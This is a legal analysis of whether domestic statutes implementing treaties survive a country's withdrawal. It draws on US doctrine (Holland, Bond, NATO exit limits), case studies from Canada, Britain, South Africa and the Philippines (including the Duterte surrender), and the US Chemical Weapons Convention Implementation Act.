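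This is a reasonable answer to Rosenkranz, and it makes the loss of the statute look less like an unlawful repeal. But it also makes the statute less durable, because a president who disliked the limits could remove them by acting alone, as if they had existed only in the treaty. The rent-control cases suggest that a court might allow some time for winding down, but not that the law would last for decades.

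Golove, whose historical work Vázquez draws on, would make an exception for treaties concluded in bad faith, to prevent the government from joining a treaty only to gain power. Rosenkranz doubts that judges could apply such an exception. Vázquez shares that doubt, but thinks such a scheme unlikely because two thirds of the Senate would have to go along with it. In their argument with Hathaway, Golove and his co-author also expected a substantive statute to lapse along with its purpose, so they would presumably be less troubled than Rosenkranz if the bird law lapsed with its treaty.

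Vázquez would narrow *Holland* in one respect, by letting Congress use the extra power only to secure compliance with definite treaty obligations. Without that limit, Congress could defend almost any social legislation as a way of promoting human rights, which the UN Charter commits its members to doing. Taken literally, the limit means that Congress loses the power when the obligation ends.

### *Bond v. United States*

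The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had learned that her closest friend was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. Over several months, Bond spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

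Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault like hers, whatever the treaty required. In 2011, at an earlier stage of the case, the Court had unanimously held that a defendant may make this kind of argument. Anyone charged under an implementing statute after a withdrawal could probably make it too.

Six justices, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, decided the 2014 case without ruling on the constitutional question. They held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. Because local crime is normally a matter for the states, they looked for a clear indication that Congress had meant to take over crimes like this one, and did not find it in the statute's very broad definition of a chemical weapon. Roberts pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be a federal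 criminal.

The other three justices agreed that Bond should win but thought the statute plainly covered her chemicals, so they had to decide the constitutional question. Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, read the text much as Rosenkranz does and rejected *Holland*'s account of Congress's power. Thomas added that the treaty power itself extends only to dealings with other nations. Samuel Alito would have limited the treaty power to matters of legitimate international concern, and thought that a treaty requiring the United States to make conduct like Bond's a crime would exceed that power.

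*Holland* therefore still binds lower courts, though the majority did nothing to strengthen it. The Court also did not address what happens to a statute after withdrawal, because the United States was still a party to the convention.

If courts follow the majority's narrow reading and assume that Congress did not mean to reach local conduct, a broadly worded implementing statute will preserve less of the treaty than its text suggests, both before and after withdrawal. Congress can reduce that risk by describing more precisely the conduct it wants to ban.

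### Why the commerce power usually settles the matter

Rosenkranz's problem does not arise if Congress could have passed the same statute without a treaty. Congress can regulate trade between the states and with other countries, so it needs no treaty to ban the commercial manufacture of a chemical or require a licence to export a missile part. Withdrawal removes one reason for such a law, but Congress still has the power to pass it.

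Federal drug law is an example. While Rosenkranz was writing, the Supreme Court was considering *Gonzales v. Raich*, a challenge to the Controlled Substances Act. One argument in an outside brief was that the Court should, if necessary, uphold the Act as a means of carrying out an international drug treaty. In June 2005 the Court instead upheld the Act under the commerce power, even for marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. The United States could now leave the drug treaty without creating this doubt about the Act.

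Congress has also passed implementing laws that do not depend on a treaty. The Congressional Research Service cites the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which carries out the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding international scheme against trade in conflict diamonds.

Even the Migratory Bird Treaty Act may now be constitutional without a treaty to support it, because courts have read the commerce power far more broadly since the late 1930s than they did in 1920. In *Andrus v. Allard*, a 1979 case about the sale of eagle feathers, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was a mistake to assume the commerce power does not reach migratory wildlife.

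A court can rely on the commerce power even if Congress did not name it, because the Court held in *Woods* that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress claimed to be using. But someone has to argue that the commerce power applies. In *Bond* the government had disavowed that power in the trial court, which is largely why the parties spent the case arguing about treaties.

A statute is safer if it states its connection to interstate commerce. After *Lopez*, Congress re-enacted the ban on guns near schools but limited it to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. Federal appeals courts have upheld the new version.

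The statutes vulnerable to withdrawal are those that cover conduct with little connection to trade. According to Rosenkranz, two appeals courts upheld the federal hostage-taking statute as a means of implementing the 1979 convention against taking hostages. If the United States left that convention, prosecutors might have to find another constitutional basis for the law.

Human rights statutes could be more vulnerable to withdrawal than laws on chemicals and exports, which are usually constitutional without a treaty. Vázquez gives the example of a federal ban on executing pregnant women, which would carry out a definite treaty obligation but has no obvious link to commerce. This complicates Hathaway's case for legislation, which used human rights as an example of protections worth keeping without a treaty partner, because some of those protections may be the ones that most need the treaty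 to be constitutional.

### Statutes that forbid the exit

Congress can also try to stop the president from leaving a treaty, but that raises a different constitutional question that is harder for Congress.

In 2023 Congress enacted what appears to be the first statute forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty without legislative approval. Section 1250A of that year's defence authorization act prohibits the president from suspending or ending American membership of NATO unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. It also bars the use of federal funds for an unapproved exit and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days beforehand.

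The Justice Department had already rejected limits of this kind. Its Office of Legal Counsel noted in a 2018 opinion on NAFTA that Congress had placed no restriction on withdrawal. In its 2020 opinion on the Open Skies notice requirement, the office concluded that Congress could not impose one, because the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch had apparently never claimed this publicly before. As of February 2026, the office had not withdrawn the 2020 opinion.

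No court has ruled on section 1250A, and a court might decline to. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought the dispute was a political one that judges should not decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case came too early, because Congress had taken no formal step to oppose the president. Section 1250A is a formal step, so Powell's reason for dismissal would no longer apply.

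Both sides can draw on a later dispute over a statute on how passports record births in Jerusalem. In 2012 the Court held that judges could decide whether the statute was constitutional. In 2015 it struck the statute down because only the president has the power to recognise foreign states. The executive would argue that leaving a treaty is similar. Its opponents could reply that the Constitution gives the Senate a role in making treaties but not in recognising states.

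Anyone who sued would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. The Senate's early version of section 1250A included a way to authorize a lawsuit on behalf of either chamber, but the final text omitted it. Companies that benefit from NATO purchasing rules might try to sue instead. Even a successful suit could achieve little, because a judge who ordered the president to keep the country in NATO might still be unable to make the president defend an ally.

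An implementing statute avoids most of these difficulties. In its 2020 opinion, the Justice Department distinguished Congress's authority to carry out treaties in domestic law from an attempt to control diplomacy, and objected only to the latter. A president could therefore be right that section 1250A is unconstitutional and still have to carry out the chemical weapons statute after leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention.

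Congress can also legislate once a president has announced an exit. After Carter gave Taiwan notice that the United States would end their defence treaty, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States "will make available" the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself. The Congressional Research Service cites the Act as an example of what Congress could do if a president withdrew from NATO. The Act kept arms sales going without a treaty, but it did not replace the treaty's commitment to Taiwan's defence. Under the Act, the president and Congress decide how many weapons Taiwan needs.

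## What happened to implementing statutes in Canada, Britain, South Africa and the Philippines

No American court has had to decide what happens to an implementing statute after a president withdraws from the treaty, so the best evidence comes from other countries. Canada, Britain, South Africa and the Philippines each gave notice of withdrawal from a treaty while a statute on the same subject was in force, though South Africa later revoked its notice. The outcomes ranged from Canada, where Parliament repealed the statute before the withdrawal took effect, to the Philippines, where officials relied on the statute to hand a former president to an international court six years after the country had left that court's treaty. In both countries, the outcome seems to have depended more on who held power than on how well the statute was drafted.

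### Canada's Kyoto Act

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first official international targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Canada promised that its emissions for 2008 to 2012 would be 6% below their 1990 level. According to the Federal Court's *Turp v. Minister of Justice and Attorney General of Canada* (2012), the government won a non-binding House of Commons vote for ratification by 196 to 77 in December 2002 and ratified the Protocol a week later.

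The Conservatives, who had already said that Canada would not comply with the Protocol, took office in 2006 without a majority in the House. Their 2007 plan set an emissions target 34% higher than the Protocol's. The Protocol required emissions 6% below Canada's 1990 level, while the plan allowed them to be about 26% above it.

Canada's opposition parties together had enough votes to pass a law of their own. Pablo Rodriguez, a Liberal MP, introduced a bill to make Canada meet its Kyoto obligations, and it took effect in June 2007 as the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act. The Act required ministers to publish a climate change plan, make whatever regulations Canada needed to reach the 6% target, and state the cuts they expected for each year up to 2012.

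Because the bill lacked the government's support, it could not authorise any public spending. The Act was a test of lock-in from the start, because only the ministers who had opposed it could draft the regulations and find money for new programmes.

### Why the courts would not enforce the targets

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, brought three cases against the government under the new Act. One was about whether the environment minister could lawfully publish a plan that openly fell short of the Kyoto target. The other two were about the government's failure to make the regulations.

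Justice Robert Barnes rejected all three in *Friends of the Earth v. Canada* (2008), because he thought Parliament had meant to keep these questions for itself. The Act set up elaborate arrangements for ministers to report to Parliament and for Parliament to review the reports, and Barnes concluded that these were a substitute for court supervision. If Parliament had wanted a duty to comply that judges could enforce, he wrote, "it could easily have said so in clear and simple language".

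Barnes left a small role for judges, who might be able to enforce the plainly mandatory parts of the Act, such as the duties to prepare and publish plans and reports. Friends of the Earth had not complained about those duties. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with Barnes unanimously in 2009, without taking time to deliberate, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

The result complicates the distinction between a duty and a power, because a duty restrains an unwilling executive only if a judge is prepared to enforce it. A target for a whole country's emissions over five years is hard to enforce, even when an Act requires regulations to meet it and so appears to impose a duty. A judge would have to decide which mix of taxes, standards and subsidies was enough, and some of those would need money that the Act could not provide. A judge can much more easily order a minister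 to publish a report by a certain date or to refuse a particular licence.

Barnes also pointed out that political accountability matters more when a government holds only a minority of seats. That was reasonable in 2008, since the opposition could have voted the government out over its climate policy. However, it never did, and the government did not change course. The University of Victoria's *Turp v. Canada (Minister of Justice and Attorney General)*, a summary of the later case about withdrawal, states that the government never complied with the Act.

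### The repeal and the *Turp* case

The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011, so they no longer needed opposition votes. On 6 December the cabinet authorised the foreign minister to take Canada out of the Kyoto Protocol, and the minister gave notice on 15 December. Under the Protocol, the withdrawal would take effect a year later.

Canada's Parliament repealed the Kyoto Act on 29 June 2012, through a budget bill of more than 400 pages that also changed dozens of other laws. MPs who wanted to keep the Act would have had to vote against the budget. Since one Parliament cannot bind the next, the opposition majority of 2007 could not prevent the repeal.

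Canada therefore had an international obligation but no statute to carry it out during its last five and a half months in the Protocol. Its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the target's five-year period ended.

Daniel Turp, a law professor, had asked the Federal Court in January 2012 to declare the withdrawal unlawful. Justice Simon Noël heard the case about three weeks before the repeal and dismissed it less than three weeks after the repeal. Turp mainly argued that the Kyoto Act had taken away ministers' prerogative power to leave the Protocol.

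Noël accepted that a statute can limit the prerogative. He relied on *De Keyser's Royal Hotel*, a British case from 1920, which established that once Parliament has regulated something, ministers must follow the statute and cannot use the prerogative instead. In 2002, the Supreme Court of Canada discussed whether a statute can also limit the prerogative by necessary implication, without saying so expressly. Its judges split six to three over whether a particular statute had done so, which Noël took as a sign of how difficult the question can be.

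Turp could not cite any section of the Kyoto Act that mentioned withdrawal, so he relied on its title and purpose clause, both of which referred to ensuring that Canada met its Kyoto obligations. Noël replied that the Protocol allowed members to leave, so Canada was complying with it by giving proper notice. He added that Barnes had already found no enforceable duty to meet the target, and that nothing else in the Act limited the power to withdraw.

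Turp also argued that the government should have consulted the House of Commons, since the House had voted for ratification in 2002. Noël answered that the motion was not binding. Parliament could have passed a law requiring a vote before withdrawal, but it had not. But he rejected the government's claim that a ruling would be pointless. If ministers had broken a law, he wrote, a court declaration saying so would be in the public interest.

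Noël's point about the withdrawal clause shows a weakness in the Act's drafting. The Act required Canada to meet its obligations under the Protocol, and after 15 December 2012 Canada would have had none. Even without the repeal, the Act's main duty would probably have had no effect from that day. If Parliament had instead written an emissions limit of 94% of the 1990 level into the Act, without referring to the Protocol, the limit would have survived withdrawal until Parliament changed it, though a majority opposed to the Act could still have repealed it.

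### Why a similar argument succeeded in Britain

In *Miller*, the 2017 case about leaving the European Union, British ministers made much the same argument as Canada's ministers had. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them by eight justices to three, holding that they could not give notice of withdrawal without an Act of Parliament. The Canadian and British courts agreed that the executive runs foreign affairs and that a statute can limit its power to do so. They reached different results mainly because the two statutes did different things.

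Through the European Communities Act 1972, people in Britain could rely on European law in British courts. In January 2017, for example, a French nurse in Leeds had a right under European law to go on working there and could take an employer or an official to court over it. Withdrawal would end that right. Both sides in *Miller* also assumed that ministers could not take back a notice once they had given it, so the notice alone would sooner or later change domestic law. (The European Union's own court ruled in 2018 that a member can in fact revoke its notice.)

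The Kyoto Act gave Canadians no comparable right. They could not sue a power station for exceeding Canada's target, and after *Friends of the Earth* they could not sue the government over it either. Canada's withdrawal from the Protocol therefore took away no right that a court would have enforced.

Neither statute mentioned withdrawal, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions from that. Noël held that ministers still had the power to leave because nothing in the Kyoto Act had taken it away. The majority in *Miller* held that ministers had no power to remove rights that people held under British law, because the 1972 Act had not given them that power.

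Lord Reed, one of the three dissenters, thought Parliament had given European law effect only for as long as the treaties applied to Britain. On his reading, leaving the treaties would not conflict with the 1972 Act, because the Act already allowed for the possibility that they would stop applying. This is close to the argument that a self-terminating clause carries out the legislature's own decision. His argument is serious enough that a drafter who wanted a statute to restrain withdrawal would be wise to address withdrawal expressly.

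The victory did not delay Britain's exit. The prime minister, Theresa May, had promised to give notice by the end of March 2017, and she did so on 29 March after Parliament passed a short, two-section act authorising it. The requirement for a vote did not change the result because MPs from both main parties felt obliged to respect the 2016 referendum.

### What Parliament kept of European law

Repealing the 1972 Act would have left large gaps in British law, because many rules on food, chemicals, aviation and employment depended on it. Parliament avoided this with the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which repealed the 1972 Act but turned most of the European law then in force into domestic law that British ministers and legislators could change later. The change took full effect at the end of 2020.

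Under the 2018 Act, European rules stayed in force unless someone acted to remove them. Their survival was at first weak evidence of lock-in, since the government wanted them to continue while it decided what to replace. A bill that ministers introduced in September 2022 provided a better test because it reversed the default, so that most of the remaining rules would expire at the end of 2023 unless someone acted to save them.

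The government gave up the automatic expiry in May 2023, even though it had a large majority in the Commons. Officials were busy working out which of several thousand rules they needed to keep, and businesses, unions and the House of Lords had objected. The final act listed nearly 600 measures for removal, many of them obsolete, and kept the rest. It also ended the priority that European rules had over other British laws.

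This fits the theory that laws survive when people have organised themselves around them. The treaties no longer bound Britain, and one party controlled both the cabinet and the Commons, so there was no formal obstacle to repealing the rules. But companies had built their products and paperwork around them, and reviewing thousands of rules in a little over a year would have taken a great deal of work for a modest benefit. A single ban that a minister could repeal in one clause would be much less protected.

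### South Africa's blocked exit

The Rome Statute is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. South Africa's Parliament implemented it through an act of 2002. In June 2015 Omar al-Bashir, the president of Sudan, whom the ICC wanted for genocide, came to Johannesburg for a summit. A campaign group obtained a court order to keep him in the country, but officials let him fly home. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that they had broken the 2002 act, which required them to arrest him. That duty led the government to decide to leave the ICC, and it gave notice that October. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, sued, and the High Court in Pretoria ruled in February 2017 that the notice was invalid because the government had not first obtained Parliament's approval. The court relied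 mainly on the constitution, under which Parliament must approve such treaties before they bind the country. The government revoked its notice in March and later dropped a bill that would have repealed the 2002 act. The act probably survived for political as well as legal reasons, because the governing party had a majority in Parliament and could have voted for both the exit and the repeal.

### A Philippine law passed before ratification

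The Philippines passed Republic Act 9851 in 2009, two years before it ratified the Rome Statute. The Act made genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity punishable in Philippine courts. Its prohibitions did not depend on the country's membership in the ICC.

Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 and began a "war on drugs" in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. The ICC's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of the killings in February 2018. Duterte's government gave notice the following month that it was withdrawing from the court, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019.

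Duterte's allies controlled both chambers of Congress, but the Act stayed in force. It was even of some use to the government, which said in its withdrawal notice that it remained committed to fighting atrocity crimes and that the country had its own legislation against them. Keeping the Act posed little risk to Duterte as long as Philippine prosecutors answered to him.

Opposition senators and two other groups of petitioners challenged the withdrawal in the Philippine Supreme Court. In *Pangilinan v. Cayetano* (2021), the court dismissed their petitions because the country had already left. It also set out limits for future presidents, who may not withdraw alone from an agreement joined under a statute, or from one that the Senate has said they may leave only with its consent. These limits are a modest version of Koh's mirror principle for leaving treaties.

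The court in *Pangilinan* made two further points that later became important. It said that a country that leaves the Rome Statute keeps the obligations it took on as a member, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the Arrest, Surrender, and Proceedings* (2025), from the University of the Philippines' Institute of International Legal Studies. It also said that a domestic statute prevails over a treaty when the two conflict, as the UP College of Law's *From Senator to Fugitive* notes. This second point would protect Republic Act 9851 against an argument that it ceased to apply when the Philippines withdrew from the treaty.

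### What section 17 allows

Under Section 17 of the Act, if an international court is already investigating or prosecuting a crime that the Act covers, Philippine authorities "may dispense with" their own investigation "in the interest of justice". Instead, they "may surrender or extradite suspected or accused persons" to "the appropriate international court, if any", or to another state.

Both sentences of section 17 use "may", so the authorities can surrender a suspect or refuse to. The section doesn't require the Philippines to be a member of the court seeking the suspect. A president who disliked the ICC could decline to use section 17 without violating it, and a later president could start using it without going to Congress.

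The end of section 17 is less clear. The words "pursuant to the applicable extradition laws and treaties" follow the reference to another state. *From Senator to Fugitive*, a blog post published by the college, takes them to cover international courts too, so that officials who surrender someone to the ICC must follow the Rome Statute's procedure. They more naturally apply only to extradition to another state. If the blog post is right, part of section 17 still depends on a treaty, and that part might be of no use for crimes committed after the withdrawal, to which the Rome Statute no longer applies.

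### The surrender of Duterte

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Duterte in June 2022. The ICC issued a warrant for Duterte in March 2025, and Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport on 11 March and put him on a chartered plane that night. His children filed petitions for his release on 12 March, while he was en route, and the ICC took custody of him early on 13 March, according to *SC's Du30 ruling raises questions* (Murcia, 2026).

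Lawyers disagreed about whether the arrest was legal, and the Institute of International Legal Studies set out four views. Some thought section 17 was enough. Others said Duterte should have seen a Philippine judge, because article 59 of the Rome Statute requires a state that arrests a suspect to bring that person promptly before a "competent judicial authority". A third group thought article 59 no longer applied because the Philippines had left the statute, so police had only to respect Duterte's constitutional rights. A fourth thought article 59 did apply and that the government had satisfied it by explaining the charges, reading Duterte his rights, giving him access to a lawyer and taking him before the country's chief prosecutor.

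The case of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, supports the more relaxed view. Officials in the Central African Republic confirmed his identity, told him about the warrant and handed him over in just under an hour, and ICC judges accepted that as a surrender. The UP College of Law post also notes that the ICC has refused to drop cases over irregular arrests, though it might do so if the suspect had been tortured. If officials violate a suspect's rights, the suspect may only be able to claim compensation.

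Surrendering a suspect is therefore quite unlike most conduct an implementing statute covers. A government that wants to do it has to succeed only once, and a domestic court can do little afterwards, whereas a ban on making a chemical works only if officials keep applying it.

### What the Philippine Supreme Court left open

The Duterte children had asked for habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge and justify the detention. The Supreme Court dismissed their petitions nine to four in a decision dated 11 November 2026 and published about two weeks later. *Supreme Court Dismisses Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions, Declares Issue Moot* (Murcia, 2026) reports that the majority thought the case was moot because Philippine officials no longer held Duterte and a Philippine court cannot give orders to a court in The Hague. The majority stressed that it was not declaring the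 arrest lawful.

The decision therefore does little to show whether section 17 is sound. Senior Associate Justice Marvic Leonen agreed with the result and saw no legal barrier to Duterte's trial in The Hague, but criticised his colleagues for giving judges and police no guidance on how to apply the section. Associate Justice Alfredo Benjamin Caguioa thought a habeas corpus case was the wrong place to give that guidance.

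Antonio Kho Jr., one of the four dissenters, would have ruled on section 17. Murcia reports that he voted to declare it unconstitutional so far as it permits surrender without adequate safeguards. Kho pointed out that extradition to another country follows an established procedure with a role for judges, while section 17 allows surrender to an international court without describing a procedure. He also thought that a request through Interpol, the international police organisation, gave Philippine police no power of arrest.

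Kho also warned that if officials can fly a suspect abroad before a judge has time to act, every later challenge "will become moot by design". The government's lawyers had argued that the case depended too much on its own facts to justify an exception to the rule on moot cases, according to GMA News.

Another dissenter, Ramon Paul Hernando, also questioned section 17, because it does not name the authorities who may carry out a surrender. *Supreme Court Justices Clash Over Dismissal of Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions* (Murcia, 2026) describes replies from two members of the majority. Maria Filomena Singh argued that surrender differs from extradition because the ICC is not a state. Raul Villanueva thought the warrant was valid and officials had followed proper procedures.

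The other two dissenters, Amy Lazaro-Javier and Henri Jean Paul Inting, objected mainly to the court leaving the arrest unexamined. Lazaro-Javier accepted that the court could not bring Duterte back, but she argued that a ruling against the arrest would still have limited what the government could do next, and that the government could have sent the ICC a diplomatic note about the ruling (Murcia, 2026, *Lazaro-Javier says government can notify ICC if Duterte arrest ruled unconstitutional*).

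### The dela Rosa case

The same questions have already come up again in the case of Ronald dela Rosa, known as "Bato", who is not yet in The Hague. He was Duterte's national police chief during the drug war and is now a senator. The ICC issued a warrant for him in November 2025 and made it public on 11 May 2026. National Bureau of Investigation agents tried and failed to arrest him at the Senate that day. He sought protection in the building and escaped on the night of 13 May, after gunshots there.

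Dela Rosa has asked the Supreme Court to rule that officials may not arrest or surrender him without a warrant from a Philippine judge. On 20 May the court voted nine to five, with one other vote, against blocking an arrest while it considered the case. Murcia (2026) reports in *Bato renews SC plea to block ICC arrest, cites P50-M bounty* that the refusal decided none of the constitutional questions. On 1 June Dela Rosa asked the court to reconsider, and he asked again in October after the government offered 50 million pesos for his capture.

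According to the newspaper column *Curious case of Bato* (Chico, 2026), the government has relied on Republic Act 9851 in handling this warrant. Police were still looking for dela Rosa as of 2 December (Villamente, 2026, *PNP Intensifies Manhunt for Senator Bato Dela Rosa Amid ICC Arrest Warrant*). If they find him and fly him out within hours, the case before the Supreme Court may again become moot.

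If the court rules first and agrees with Kho, the government would probably need Congress to pass a new law with a proper surrender procedure. The Senate has already sheltered one of the people that law would affect. The Act's ban on atrocity crimes would stay in force, but the government might be unable to use the Act to send suspects to The Hague until Congress agreed.

### Statute, treaty or change of government

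Section 17 is one possible explanation for why the Philippines surrendered Duterte. The others are that the Rome Statute still applies to crimes committed while the country was a member, and that the new government had fallen out with the Duterte family.

The ICC could still issue a warrant because, under article 127 of the treaty, a withdrawal does not affect matters the court already had under consideration. Duterte's lawyers argued that the court lost jurisdiction when the Philippines left. The pre-trial judges rejected this argument in October 2025, according to JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case* (2026), and a majority of the five appeal judges later agreed with them, according to VERA Files' *Duterte to stay put in detention as ICC rejects his appeal*. The charges cover 1 November 2011 to 16 March 2019, the period of Philippine membership. The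 trial had opened by 1 December 2026, according to Interaksyon's *From Senate corridors to ICC courtroom* (2026).

It is less certain that the treaty still required the Philippines to arrest anyone. Article 127 preserves a duty to cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before the withdrawal. The preliminary examination began in time, but ICC judges did not authorise a full investigation until 2021. The ICC can have jurisdiction over a crime even if the former member has no duty to help. In practice, such a duty also depends on a government willing to carry it out. Such a rule would do little for an arms control treaty, which mainly limits what a country does in future, while the ICC can still try people for what they did before the exit.

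The change of government best explains the timing. Section 17 had the same wording under Duterte and Marcos, and Marcos also refused to help the ICC for much of his first two years in office. According to the Philippine Senate's *Chairperson's Report* on the arrest, the administration announced a change of position in January 2025, during a fierce dispute over whether to impeach Vice President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter. The arrest followed two months later. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because there was no warrant for Duterte before March 2025 and the government therefore had no earlier occasion to surrender him.

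The statute itself probably contributed less, though it still helped. Without section 17, police arresting a former president would have had no Philippine law that clearly allowed them to hand him over, and some officials might have refused. A judge would also have had a stronger reason to intervene quickly. But the plane left before any judge could act, and the majority in November 2026 did not rely on section 17 to dismiss the petitions, so a determined government might have managed the surrender without the statute.

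The Philippine case is good evidence that a statutory power can survive a hostile president and remain available to the next one, but not of lock-in, since section 17 did not require anyone in power to act against their wishes. The Act's criminal prohibitions are a better test of lock-in, and their record is worse. They were in force throughout the drug war, yet ICC judges concluded in 2021 that the Philippines was unwilling to pursue the people who had designed it.

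Killings committed after 16 March 2019 would be a harder test of Republic Act 9851, because the Act still applies to them but the ICC has no jurisdiction. If Philippine prosecutors tried senior officials for those killings, especially under a government that did not welcome the trials, that would be much stronger evidence that the Act can take the treaty's place.

| Statute | Who controlled the legislature | Did it set duties? | Who could sue | Outcome |
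|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Kyoto Act, 2007 | Opposition parties in 2007, the government from 2011 | Yes, but judges would not enforce the targets | Campaigners and a law professor sued, and lost | Repealed before the exit took effect |
| Britain: European Communities Act, 1972 | The governing party, with support from the opposition for giving notice | Yes, and people could enforce their rights in court | People with rights under European law | Parliament approved the exit and kept most of the rules |
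| South Africa: Rome Statute act, 2002 | The governing party | Yes, including a duty to arrest suspects | Campaigners and an opposition party sued, and won | Notice revoked, repeal bill dropped |
| Philippines: Republic Act 9851, 2009 | The president's allies at the time of the exit | It banned the crimes, but surrender was optional | Senators and the Duterte family sued, but judges found both cases moot | Survived the exit, and a later government used it |

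## How the American chemical weapons statute works and what would survive withdrawal

The United States has not left the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the effect of withdrawal on the implementing statute is untested, but the statute's wording allows a fairly confident prediction. The ban on making or possessing chemical weapons would probably continue almost unchanged. International inspections would stop, and companies would have a good argument that they no longer had to send reports to the government.

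The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which some proposals for AI rules take as a model, has no clause that ends it if the country withdraws from the treaty. The whole Act would therefore very probably stay in force, but any section that only works while the country is a member would have no effect.

### What members must put into law

The Convention took effect in April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. They must also pass laws that bind the people and companies under their control. VERTIC, a London group that helps states draft such laws, says in its guide *National Implementation Measures* that members need criminal legislation in particular, and must ensure that toxic chemicals on their territory are used only for peaceful purposes.

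The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members' chemical plants and tracks their laws. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the minimum those laws should contain: definitions, controls on dangerous chemicals and trade in them, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over crimes abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. Members whose chemical industry handles enough of the relevant substances need further rules.

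### The criminal ban

Section 229 of the federal criminal code, the central provision of the American Act, bans anyone from knowingly developing, making, acquiring, transferring, keeping, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon, or helping someone else do so. A court can impose any term of years in prison, and the penalty is death or life imprisonment if the crime kills someone. The ban also applies to Americans abroad, and to attacks abroad on Americans or on American government property.

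The ban doesn't take its key terms from the treaty. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" by acting on life processes. It counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. The Act lists the permitted purposes itself:

- peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine
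- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses unrelated to chemical weapons
- law enforcement, including riot control and executions

Managers of a company that made a kilogram of nerve agent for sale would be committing the same crime the day after withdrawal as the day before. The statute would also cover new nerve agents, because its definition depends on what a chemical does, not whether it is on a list. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the statute in *Bond* would still exclude some local crimes.

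Someone facing forfeiture under the Act can argue in defence that the property was for a purpose the Convention allows. That defence would probably survive withdrawal, because the Act defines the Convention as the document that opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and a judge can read that document whether or not the United States is a party to it. Withdrawal therefore threatens references to the treaty's text much less than provisions that need the treaty to be in force.

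Under the Act, if the president finds after a hearing that someone has violated section 229, the president "may" also suspend or revoke that person's right to export goods or technology from the United States. This power doesn't depend on the treaty either, but a president who had lost interest in the subject could leave it unused.

### How an inspection works

OPCW inspectors can carry out a routine inspection of an American plant to check that it is doing what its owner reported. They can also carry out a challenge inspection anywhere if another member country suspects a violation and requests one.

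For a routine inspection, the OPCW notifies the American government. Officials must pass written notice to the owner within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, and ask for consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant from a federal judge. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement covers everything the Act requires.

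To get a warrant, the government must first show that the Convention "is in force for the United States". After withdrawal, no official could truthfully swear to that, so no judge could issue the warrant. The other requirements mostly limit the burden on companies. For many plants, for example, the government must show that the site has not had more than one routine inspection that year.

An owner could still invite inspectors in, but the OPCW would have no reason to send them. Challenge inspections would also end, since only another member can request one. The Act would still make it a crime to obstruct an inspection "authorized by this Act", but no such inspections would take place.

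American officials could not take over the inspectors' work under the Act, which only has federal employees accompany the international team. One of those employees must be an FBI agent, and none may come from the environmental or workplace safety agencies, presumably because companies feared that a weapons inspection would turn into a search for other violations. To replace the international inspections, the government would have to rely on other laws or ask Congress for a new one.

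The inspection rules therefore have much the same effect as a self-terminating clause, although they don't use the word "terminate". Anyone checking whether a statute would outlast withdrawal from a treaty has to read its conditions for warrants and licences as well as its final provisions.

### Company records and reports

The Convention sorts its listed chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how many legitimate uses they have. Companies that handle these chemicals have to tell their governments, which pass the information to the OPCW.

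The Act calls for regulations requiring companies that handle a chemical "subject to the Convention" to keep records and allow access to them. The regulations must also require these companies to submit the reports that the government reasonably needs to give the OPCW the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work under the treaty.

That limit protects companies from unnecessary paperwork while the United States is a member. After an exit, the OPCW would have no work to do in the United States, and a company could argue that the minimum necessary was now nothing. The duty to keep records looks safer, because a judge could still look up which chemicals are in the schedules. But a company might argue that no chemical in the United States was "subject to" a treaty the country had left.

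A statute can in principle require companies to keep reporting to their own government after withdrawal from a treaty, but the American chemical weapons statute does this poorly. Congress could have avoided the problem by also requiring any reports that officials need to enforce the criminal ban.

### What would be left

The Act requires the president to designate the State Department as the national authority, which works with the OPCW and coordinates the other departments that carry out the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 study *Chemical Weapons Convention*, President Clinton made the designation by executive order in June 1999. After withdrawal, the department would no longer represent a member state at the OPCW, but its domestic duties would continue.

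A section near the end of the Act also forbids officials from testing chemical or biological agents on people, except for purposes the Act permits. The section does not refer to the treaty.

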